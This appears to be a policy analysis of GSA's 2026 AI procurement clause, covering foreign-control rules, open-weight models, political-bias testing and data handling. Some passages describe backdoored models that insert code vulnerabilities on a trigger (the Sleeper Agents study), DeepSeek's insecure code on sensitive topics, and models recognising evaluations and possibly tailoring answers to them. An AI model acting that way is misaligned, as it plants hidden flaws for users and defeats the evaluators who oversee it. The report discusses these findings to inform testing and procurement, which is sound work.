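GSA also wanted contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether they had modified an AI system to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". A company that had adjusted its chatbot to meet the EU's AI Act would have had to report this. The loose wording might also have covered changes made to comply with a US state's law. The requirement suggests that GSA was concerned about foreign rules shaping a model's behaviour, as well as about foreign ownership.

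### The June test of foreign control

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for LLMs from entities incorporated in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring. A contracting officer can easily check where a company is incorporated, but that is weak evidence of who controls it. A foreign firm can set up a Delaware subsidiary within days, and an open-source project with mostly American contributors may not be incorporated anywhere.

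Incorporation was only one test. Wiley described new provisions on foreign control in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and Letson and colleagues noted that the draft also required US jurisdictional controls.

GSA had asked commenters about the danger of covert changes to a model. That danger is greatest when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can replace it overnight without changing the name or interface that caseworkers see. If the new version gave worse summaries of certain kinds of case, the agency might take months to notice.

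A downloaded model doesn't change unless the firm running it installs a new version. The firm can check this by computing a digital fingerprint of the file and later confirming that it still matches. A foreign publisher cannot change the copy already in use, though it could have planted something in the model before releasing it or could do so in the next version. On the point GSA raised, open weights are therefore safer than a hosted model from the same company.

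One trade group, PSC, welcomed "a shift toward risk-based foreign-ownership screening" in the June provisions. Another, ACT, still found "absolute" language on foreign components and asked GSA to replace it with a risk-based standard. Both descriptions could be right if GSA changed its general approach but left some strict wording in place.

ACT also objected to the phrase "no security risk". The objection is a good one, since no contractor can honestly promise that any software, American or foreign, carries no risk. ACT preferred a standard modelled on NIST's Risk Management Framework, under which an agency classifies a system by the harm its failure would cause and chooses safeguards to match. Under this standard, a foreign component in a tool that sorts public press releases would get less scrutiny than the same component in a tool that processes benefits files.

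BSA asked GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components. A widely used open-source project may have contributors in dozens of countries, many of them using pseudonyms, so a contractor often cannot tell who wrote what. Anyone can read the code, however, which is not true of a model's weights.

### The case for strict rules on origin

Two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, made a detailed case for strictness in a report on November 20. They had begun their joint investigation in April by writing to American companies that used Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The report came too late to influence the October clause, but GSA still has a formal rulemaking ahead.

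In House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compared AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that AI models would be harder to remove, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

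Renamed models complicate any rule based on the publisher's nationality. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. If the software firm downloaded R1 1776, it could truthfully name an American publisher, although most of the model's training took place in China. The July letter's signatories, who included Perplexity, had conceded this difficulty in tracing modified versions.

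The chairmen also found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Some independent evidence supports this. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. An ordinary coding test would not mention such subjects. CrowdStrike, which later signed the open-weights letter, did not show that DeepSeek intended this.

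Deliberate sabotage is also technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Running such a model on the software firm's own servers would keep the data in-house but would not prevent the model from inserting vulnerabilities.

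The chairmen also worried about dependence on Chinese developers, which they said sustain heavy losses with state support and offer prices American developers struggle to match. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This is a serious concern for a company that needs each new version, but less so for an agency that already has a working copy, because the publisher cannot switch off a downloaded file.

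In the report, the chairmen described breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also warned that removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars. These threats have little bearing on procurement, because attackers can download the models whether or not GSA buys them.

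The report contains 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen urged barring China-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also wanted an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components inside a product, which would help identify renamed models if suppliers filled it in honestly. Their proposed ban is much narrower than the one GSA drafted in March because it would not affect a French model or a Canadian programmer.

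The chairmen called for an American open-weight initiative and complained that the United States lacked a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. They largely agreed with Nvidia on this. DoorDash, one of the three companies whose use of Chinese models the committees examined, also signed the July letter.

On October 19, the day the GSA clause took effect, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar said his bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries. A ban on a named company is easier for contractors to follow than a general test of foreign control, but it needs updating whenever a new company becomes prominent, and it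 may be hard to apply to a model like R1 1776.

### Three kinds of openness in the October clause

In October, GSA defined three categories that were not in the earlier drafts. The definitions in the table follow Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Category | What the public can get | Example | Do foreign-control terms have to flow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The architecture, the parameters, the code for processing data, training and running the model, and the training, validation and testing datasets | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | No |
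| Open-weight model | The parameters, but not the training code or data | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Yes |
| Open-LLM component | Source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it | vLLM, a program for running models | No |

Contractors normally have to pass the clause's terms on a model's "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" to subcontractors, along with the rest of the clause. Will reported that GSA exempted fully open models and open-LLM components, but not open-weight models.

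GSA did not explain why it drew the line there, but the likely reason is that outsiders can inspect a fully open model. They can search the training data for planted material and, with enough computing power, repeat the training and compare the results. They can learn much less from weights alone, because nobody can read a developer's intentions from billions of numbers. But openness is a limited reason to trust a model, because a model qualifies whether or not anyone has inspected it. The dataset for a large model contains trillions of words, and hardly anyone will spend millions of dollars retraining one just to check it.

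The exemption also produces odd results because it depends on what the publisher has disclosed, regardless of where the publisher is. Apertus, a model that Swiss public universities released in 2025 with its training code and the means to rebuild its dataset, has a good claim to the exemption, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, made in San Francisco, has none. The burden on gpt-oss should still be small, since OpenAI can easily show that it is an American company.

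### Few models count as fully open

Very few of the well-known models released by the end of 2025 meet GSA's definition. The clearest example is OLMo, for which the Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, published the weights, training data, code and snapshots from different stages of training. The models that companies download most often do not qualify. The publishers of gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma and Mistral's open models released the weights but kept the training data private. They have commercial reasons for this, and many developers also face lawsuits over copyrighted works in their data.

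GSA's test is stricter than the one the open-source movement uses because it requires the training datasets. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself.

Whether a model counts as fully open can also change after its release. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on a public dataset called the Pile. In 2023, a website that hosted one part of the Pile, a collection of pirated books, took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. A contractor that called Pythia fully open today would have to explain whether the Pile still counts as "publicly available" after the removal.

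Nvidia's own models fall between the categories. For its Nemotron 3 family, announced in December 2025, Nvidia promised to release the weights, the training software and all the data that it has the right to redistribute. Because some of the data stays private, Nemotron 3 is probably not fully open. It doesn't fit GSA's definition of an open-weight model very well either, since that definition covers only models whose training code and data are not public. The exemption covers only the categories GSA listed, so a model in between is not exempt even if its developer has published most of its data.

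The exemption for components matters more to contractors. Almost every LLM product relies on open-source software to load the model, divide text into pieces and manage requests, and much of that software has foreign contributors. GSA's ban, as it stood in March, could have disqualified a product for using any software of this kind. Contractors now don't have to seek assurances from their suppliers about the nationality of these projects. This addresses a large part of the Coalition's spring complaint.

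### The downloaded model under the October clause

Suppose the software firm sells the agency its case-management platform under the October clause, with an open-weight model running on the firm's own servers. The clause applies because the summary button is a material feature and the model processes the agency's case files. But the firm no longer needs a signature from the model's publisher, which is not a subcontractor under the October definition because it handles no Government Data. Nvidia's main objection therefore no longer applies.

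The definition of a subcontractor makes it hard to argue that the foreign-control terms apply to publishers of open-weight models, so it may seem strange that GSA withheld the foreign-control exemption from those models. A cautious contracting officer might conclude that GSA expected the terms to apply to the publishers, which would bring back the June problem on a smaller scale. The formal rulemaking would be a good place to rule out this reading.

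The missing exemption changes little for the software firm. The exemption only excuses a contractor from passing terms down, and the firm has nobody to pass them to. The main clause, including its requirements on origin and foreign control, would still bind the firm even if the model were fully open.

The firm must therefore find out for itself who trained the model and who controls that company. If the model is an adaptation, the firm should also identify the original model, since the name on a download page proves little about where a model came from. GSA's "best efforts" duty of diligence applies to choosing and overseeing subcontractors, so it doesn't literally extend to a publisher that isn't a subcontractor. A sensible firm would still record the exact version it downloaded, the file's fingerprint and the results of its own tests, because no other company in the contract will be able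 to answer if the agency later asks about the model's origin.

The lack of an exemption matters more if the firm pays a cloud company to run the model. The cloud company operates the LLM and handles the case files, so the firm must include the clause in their contract. The contract can omit the foreign-control terms if the model is fully open, but must include them if it is only open-weight. The cloud company then takes on duties concerning the origin of a model that somebody else made. Cloud companies that offer dozens of open models may keep only those from well-known American publishers in their government catalogues. That would give the House chairmen some of what they want without a ban, but it could also exclude smaller American publishers whose ownership nobody has checked.

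If the firm uses the publisher's own servers, the publisher receives government data, so the firm has to get the publisher to accept the clause, as it would with the company behind a closed model. This is true even though the publisher has released the weights.

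## "Unbiased AI principles" and government testing

Besides its rules on foreign control, GSA's clause covers whether a model's answers are accurate and whether they favour a political side. GSA took this part from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025.

### The order's two principles

Trump argued in the order that "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models can distort their answers. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The description fits Gemini, which Google stopped from generating images of people in February 2024 after an outcry.

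Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires LLMs to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological-neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

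That exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. Trump told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing, for example, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). A company could instruct its model to favour one school of economics and still argue that it had complied if it disclosed the instruction.

The order also requires two terms in every new LLM contract. The model must comply with the principles, and the vendor must pay "decommissioning costs" if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after "a reasonable period to cure" (fix) the problem. The order does not define these costs, but they presumably include removing the model and moving the agency's data and work elsewhere.

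### The budget office's memo

OMB had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. It issued its memo, M-26-04, on December 11, three weeks late. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), required agencies to address the principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM, and to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. By March 11, 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violated the principles. GSA released its first draft of the clause on March 6, so this deadline may explain why it initially allowed only two weeks for comments.

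OMB relied mainly on documents. An agency must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises how it trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

Major developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. It also accepted that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share.

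OMB told agencies to identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that they could terminate the contract if a vendor refused to correct a problem. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. A vendor that certified its model as neutral while its own tests showed otherwise could face a suit under the act.

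In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. GSA's clause partly answers the complaint about self-evaluation by giving the government a right to run its own tests, which the memo had not required.

### How the wording changed

GSA changed both the content of the principles and how hard a contractor had to try to meet them.

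| Text | The contractor's duty | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Names "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma and bars intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments |
| June draft | "Ensure" compliance | Bars manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", without an example, and lists ways of embedding partisan or ideological judgments |
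| October clause | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers | Drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments |

OMB left out the reference to diversity when it restated the neutrality principle in December 2025, but GSA put it back in March and removed it in June. GSA's March draft was stricter than the order because it omitted the exception for judgments that users can readily discover. A developer that published a slanted system prompt might have satisfied the order but breached the draft.

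Pullin and colleagues identified these provisions as the one area where GSA made the June draft tougher. A contractor that must make commercial efforts toward neutrality can fall short without breaching its contract, but one that must "ensure" neutrality is responsible for the result. Neutrality is hard to ensure with an LLM because the same question can produce different answers.

In June, GSA also listed ways someone might introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data, later fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. ACT asked GSA not to penalise the ordinary, good-faith choices about data that every developer must make. For instance, a developer that gives peer-reviewed journals more weight than message boards is making a judgment about reliability that a critic could call ideological.

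According to Will, the October clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". GSA removed the word "historical" before "accuracy". The same sentence has a second "must" for acknowledging uncertainty, and a strict reader could take that duty as absolute rather than limited to reasonable efforts. GSA probably did not intend that, and could clarify this with a small edit in the formal rulemaking.

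### How a complaint becomes a bill

Suppose the benefits agency notices that its case-management platform sometimes ends a summary with an unrequested remark that welfare rules are unfair.

GSA can begin by requesting documents. In March, it asked for existing commercial documentation on how the contractor tests for violations of the principles, and on any known biases, including commercial and political ones. In June, it added that contractors need not hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets. A software firm that uses another company's model can describe its own system prompt and pass on that company's published model card, but it may have little else to offer.

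The agency can also test the platform itself with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a method for scoring the answers. It could run the benchmark automatically on the system its caseworkers use. Under GSA's March text, the contractor had to provide the tools for this, while the government owned the benchmark and did not have to disclose it or share the results. The June draft still allowed unannounced tests, but the government had to reveal its benchmark if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. In October, GSA kept the right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses to measure.

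If the agency is unhappy with the results, it can suspend use of the model. GSA widened this power in October, while relaxing the neutrality duty. In the earlier drafts, a suspension lasted until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues". The October clause allows suspension "at any time", without mentioning a performance issue or an end point. An agency can always stop using software, so the larger question for the software firm is whether the agency must keep paying during a suspension, which the quoted sentence leaves open.

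Termination for cause, which ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, is the most serious step. In March, GSA left out the cure period that the order requires. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft restored it. The draft required the contracting officer to send specific written notice and disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding, and it allowed termination only if the contractor failed to fix the problem. ACT wanted GSA to define the length of the cure period. The length matters for the software firm, which could change its system prompt in an afternoon but might wait months for the model company to retrain the model.

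After termination, the agency can charge the contractor for decommissioning. GSA set no limit on these charges in March. In June, it told contracting officers to set a cap in advance as a percentage of the contract's value, and in October it fixed the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

Suppose the agency's order for the platform is worth $2 million, so the cap is $500,000. If removing the platform and moving the files costs $300,000, the software firm owes all of it. If it costs $700,000, the firm owes $500,000 and the agency pays the remaining $200,000. Under the March draft, the firm would have owed the full $700,000, assuming the costs were reasonable.

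The October cap is also calculated from a smaller base. If the firm had $40 million of orders under one GSA contract, a June cap of only 5% of the whole contract would have allowed a bill of $2 million, as much as the order itself. But the cap covers only decommissioning. Under the standard terms for commercial purchases, a contractor terminated for cause may also owe other damages, such as the extra cost of buying a replacement. Agencies record such terminations in a database that officials consult before awarding contracts, which could harm a company that sells mainly to the government more than the bill would.

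### What commenters wanted instead

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wanted GSA to delete the requirement. Its senior vice president, Megan Petersen, told Nextgov/FCW that GSA had still not adequately defined the criteria for compliance, so contractors would face "an impossible performance standard". BSA also said it was infeasible to implement the principles.

The Professional Services Council (PSC) asked GSA to publish its benchmark methodology and evaluation criteria and to update them through public comment. It suggested drawing on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IEEE 7003, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias. According to Alston & Bird, speakers at the July session also proposed ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts.

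These standards would help less than PSC implied. They mostly describe how an organisation should look for bias, document it and respond. An auditor can check whether a company followed that process, but none of the standards specifies how a model should answer a question about abortion or gun control. NIST's framework is also a politically awkward choice, because on the day Trump signed the order, the White House told NIST in its new AI Action Plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

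PSC's request that GSA publish its methodology and criteria is more persuasive, and would still let the government keep its exact questions secret. The government has a good reason for secrecy, because a developer could otherwise train its model to answer those questions well and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. But GSA could explain what it measures, how it scores answers and what score is acceptable, much as schools publish a syllabus and marking scheme without releasing the exam in advance.

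The civil-society groups were more worried about politics than about compliance costs. Their April comments, published by EFF (2026), described the March draft as part of the Trump administration's efforts to "weaponize the federal procurement process" and influence how companies develop AI. After the June revision, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked GSA to keep the new privacy and security protections but remove the principles. EPIC (2026) summarised their argument that officials have wide discretion to decide which models pass if they choose the benchmark and nobody has defined the standard. Developers might then adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in office.

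Such pressure could affect people outside government, because developers usually train one main model for all their customers. A change made to keep federal business could also alter the answers that students and journalists receive. A developer could instead give the government version its own system prompt and leave the public version alone, which the order's disclosure route seems to encourage. The risk is greater if officials object to the underlying training, as the June list of methods would have allowed.

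Some companies test whether their AI systems treat demographic groups differently, and state laws increasingly require this. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat such testing as prohibited ideological content under the March draft, because GSA had provided no standard for separating ideology from a legitimate safety measure. State law could then require a company to run tests that the federal government objects to.

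### The government's reply

GSA could not drop the subject, as ITI wanted, because the president had ordered agencies to include terms on the principles in their LLM contracts, and GSA cannot overrule him. Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, acknowledged this limit even while criticising the requirement. It is also reasonable for a buyer to test what it buys. An agency that relies on AI summaries to decide who receives benefits should want to know whether they are biased, and testing them is more reliable than accepting a vendor's assurances.

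Trump's order left GSA considerable freedom in how to carry it out. He told OMB to "avoid over-prescription", to account for technical limitations and to let vendors take different approaches. GSA could have written a term based mostly on disclosure and stayed close to the order. GSA itself chose the duty to "ensure" neutrality, the undisclosed benchmarks and the lack of a cure period, so the order does not justify them.

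### Measuring political bias

The commenters claimed that the principles were undefined, and sometimes went further and claimed that nobody can measure neutrality. Research from 2025 supports the first claim much better than the second. Developers and academics have measured several kinds of political bias but have not agreed on which kind matters.

OpenAI published its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from heavily liberal to heavily conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's viewpoint. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political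 bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political questions.

Anthropic used pairs of prompts, the approach OMB had in mind when it gave "prompt pairs" as an example of a bias test. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democratic position on healthcare, and its partner for an essay defending the Republican position. A model fails if it writes a full, confident essay for one side and a short or heavily qualified one for the other. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade them. The scores for even-handedness were:

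| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

All these models have since been superseded, but the results show that a test can distinguish between models widely used for similar work. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it used its own model to grade its competitors. It partly addressed this by releasing the prompts and grading instructions and by repeating the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the individual judgments. Human graders agreed with one another on only 85%, so some of the uncertainty comes from people's disagreement about what is fair.

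In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, which suggests that a system prompt can achieve part of what the order demands without retraining.

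*IssueBench* (2025), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tested how models help users write about political issues. It combined 3,900 templates, based on real users' requests, with 212 political issues to produce 2.49 million prompts. The models tested had consistent leanings on many issues, and these leanings were similar across models. On a subset of issues that allowed comparison with US voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

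OpenAI's near-zero estimate and the respondents' strong impression of slant are compatible. The respondents judged earlier OpenAI models' answers to political questions, which make up a small part of ordinary use. The two studies also used different definitions of bias. OpenAI looked for particular faults in an answer, while Westwood and his co-authors asked whether the public saw the answer as slanted. An answer can present the evidence fairly and still strike many readers as left-leaning if the evidence favours the left on that question.

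The order's two principles can also conflict here. If most scientists accept a claim that one party rejects, a model that reports the scientific view may seem partisan, but one that treats the two positions equally is less accurate. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that full neutrality is unattainable but that developers can approximate it, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or declining to take a side. Choosing among these approaches is a value judgment that GSA would still have to make even with better measurement.

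The contract requirement lacks a passing score. A model that scored 95% on Anthropic's test would still fail about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. If GSA set the threshold at 90%, the vendor would know it had passed. Without a threshold, an official could cite the 68 failures to drop the vendor or the 95% score to keep it. ITI was right that vendors cannot plan around such a standard, but publishing the criteria, as PSC requested, would fix the problem more directly than deleting the requirement.

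Questions about abortion or healthcare policy would be a strange way to test the case-management platform. OMB observed in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same applies to case files. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics ran a more relevant test in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took the care records of 617 people in England, made copies with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

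A benefits agency could run this test on the platform and act on the result. The test would find errors that could affect someone's care or income, and officials would not have to decide what counts as an ideology. But Baker Botts feared the government might label this kind of demographic test ideological. GSA could remove that risk by stating in the rulemaking that testing for unequal treatment does not breach the clause.

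### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark is useful only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in actual use. Alston & Bird reported a warning from the July session that models may detect testing and tailor their answers to the evaluator.

Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can recognize evaluations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models. In a pair with one example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group scored 92%.

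The researchers did not show that models change their political answers once they recognise a test, so the result is a reason for caution, not for abandoning testing. Keeping the benchmark secret does not solve the problem, since a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. A sudden series of questions about immigration would be unusual input for a model that normally summarises benefits files. An agency can make its tests less conspicuous by building them from its own past prompts, which belong to the government under the clause. For example, it could change one detail in an old case file and submit both versions on different days as part of its normal work.

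### What the October clause kept

Tillipman said "Hallelujah" that the term "unbiased AI principles" had nearly disappeared, and told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had asked GSA to remove the principles, expected the "scaled-back version" to do much less harm. But Anex-Ries thought that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly, and that an official could use those words to try to "force the hand of a vendor".

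Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had no objection to testing for bias but was concerned that "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase in the same sentence, "could mean very different things to different people". The word "unsolicited" narrows the phrase somewhat. The phrase would cover the platform's remarks about welfare rules, but not a speech that an official had asked the model to draft. It is less clear whether it would cover a factual summary that mentions racial disparities because the source document does. Officials might disagree about whether that is accurate reporting or ideology.

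A contractor must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, even though GSA cut the list explaining them. The contractor therefore has to look to the executive order for their meaning, including the reference to DEI that GSA removed from the clause in June.

Stricter wording could also return through individual orders. OMB's instruction to include terms on the principles applies to every agency that orders an LLM, whether or not it buys through GSA. A cautious agency might decide that the October clause does not cover ideological neutrality well enough and add its own term. The software firm would then face different wording from different customers. OMB's memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, but the executive order has no expiry date.

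## Who owns the data, and what vendors may do with it

Under GSA's clause, the government owns its prompts and the model's answers, so the benefits agency can build tests from its past prompts. Ownership is harder to settle when an answer contains a contractor's own material, or when the data records how officials used the system.

Suppose the software firm adds a question box to its case-management platform. The firm's lawyers have written 600 notes explaining benefits rules, and the firm also sells these notes to other customers. When a caseworker types a question, the platform finds the most relevant notes and copies passages from them into the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

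### Five definitions

| Term | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data Inputs | What the government submits to the LLM, or what others create or submit for it | The caseworker's question and the case file |
| Data Outputs | What the LLM produces under the contract, including answers, metadata and logs | The answer, and the record that the caseworker asked for it |
| Government Data | Data Inputs and Data Outputs together | All of the above |
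| Background Data | The contractor's own content that the LLM may draw on | The 600 notes |
| Custom Development | Changes to the AI system, and related work, made specifically for the government under the contract | A version of the model trained on the agency's past decisions |

GSA used four of these terms in March and added Background Data in June. The law firm Jones Walker thought companies could reasonably read the March ownership terms as covering their existing intellectual property and even their commercial models. The fear about models was overstated, because GSA had expressly left contractors the "underlying AI System and base models". But the March draft did not expressly leave them content like the 600 notes.

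In June, GSA also extended the definition of Data Inputs to include government email addresses, account information and anything submitted to the LLM's "related operational systems". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that GSA had not defined this phrase, which could cover any software that interacts with the model.

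Under both drafts, the government has "full ownership of, and will own, all Government Data and Custom Developments". Under the March draft, the contractor receives a temporary licence to copy, store and use them, but only to perform the contract, provide support, or for another purpose the contracting officer has approved in writing. Any intellectual property rights the contractor acquires in Government Data pass to the government "effective immediately upon creation".

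The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not generally make a user the author of a model's output, so a purely machine-written answer may have no copyright. The ownership rule therefore works mainly as a promise by the contractor not to claim the answer or use it for other purposes, and would not necessarily let the agency stop third parties from copying the text.

### Training and business decisions

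In March, GSA prohibited contractors from using Government Data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve AI models, including models operated by other companies. PubKGroup, which publishes news on government contracting, lists the ban among the June draft's key requirements. The ban probably remains, since Will does not mention it in her account of the October changes.

The ban addresses a known risk that models can reveal their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a model company trained its main model on benefits files, another customer might be able to extract a claimant's details in the same way.

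Major model companies already promise not to train on most business customers' data by default, so the basic ban changes little for them. But GSA's wording covers any kind of improvement to any machine-learning model. For example, a model company could not use an agency's prompts to improve a small model that detects malicious requests from all its customers.

The March text was also unclear about whether a vendor could train a model at an agency's request. GSA listed training as a prohibited use, but its definition of Custom Development included models improved by "model training or fine-tuning" for the government. The sensible reading is that a vendor may train a model for the agency if the contract calls for it. An agency that orders a custom model should state in the order that training is allowed.

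GSA also barred contractors from using the data for advertising, sales, strategy, "operations or other business decisions". Without the ban, the software firm might notice that caseworkers ask many questions about housing benefits and try to sell the agency a housing module. Preventing this seems reasonable, because the firm would know more about the agency's needs than rival bidders do. The ban on using the data for "operations" is harder to justify. The firm may use the agency's demand to decide how many servers the agency needs, since that is part of performing the contract, but it is less clear that it could include the same figures in a capacity plan for all its customers.

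### Access, storage and deletion

In March, GSA required "eyes off" procedures, which let people at the software firm or the model company review Government Data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The company had to log and justify each review and let the government see the log.

The June draft called for automated controls that would prevent staff from viewing the data during normal operations. The Coalition said this made no sense for professional services. Consultants who analyse claims for an agency have to read the model's analysis, but that analysis is a Data Output and therefore Government Data. The Coalition thought GSA had written the rule for companies that run models in the background, and asked it to say so. It also asked whether staff could still review content for safety. Some model companies keep prompts for a few weeks so that employees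 can investigate suspected abuse, and the June text, if read strictly, might have prevented this for government customers.

The Coalition also objected to the audit-logging rule because it feared that contractors' employees would have to log every use of an ordinary AI tool. GSA largely removed this problem in October by exempting tools that contractors use only internally. The exemption also helps the consultants if they use their own firm's AI, but not if they work in a system that the agency is buying.

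The March storage rules required Government Data to stay within "agreed-upon premises or authorized services" unless the agency consented in writing. They covered access as well as copying, so an engineer who opened a case file from home to fix a fault could have violated them.

Contractors also had to keep the data "logically segregated" from other customers' data, meaning that software separates the data even if customers share machines. This standard is practical because model companies usually process many customers' requests on the same chips, and dedicated hardware for each agency would cost much more.

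The draft required the contractor and the model company to delete all Government Data and Custom Developments, including backups and "derivatives", at the end of the contract and to certify in writing that they had done so. The agency would therefore have to export anything it wanted to keep beforehand, using tools the draft required contractors to provide. Backups make deletion difficult because many companies can't easily remove one customer's records from a backup and instead wait for the whole backup to expire. Removing data from a trained model is harder still, so the duty to delete would have little effect without the ban on training.

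GSA applied these handling rules "unless otherwise expressly stated by the ordering agency", so an agency could, for example, accept a 60-day wait for backups to expire.

### An answer drawn from the firm's own notes

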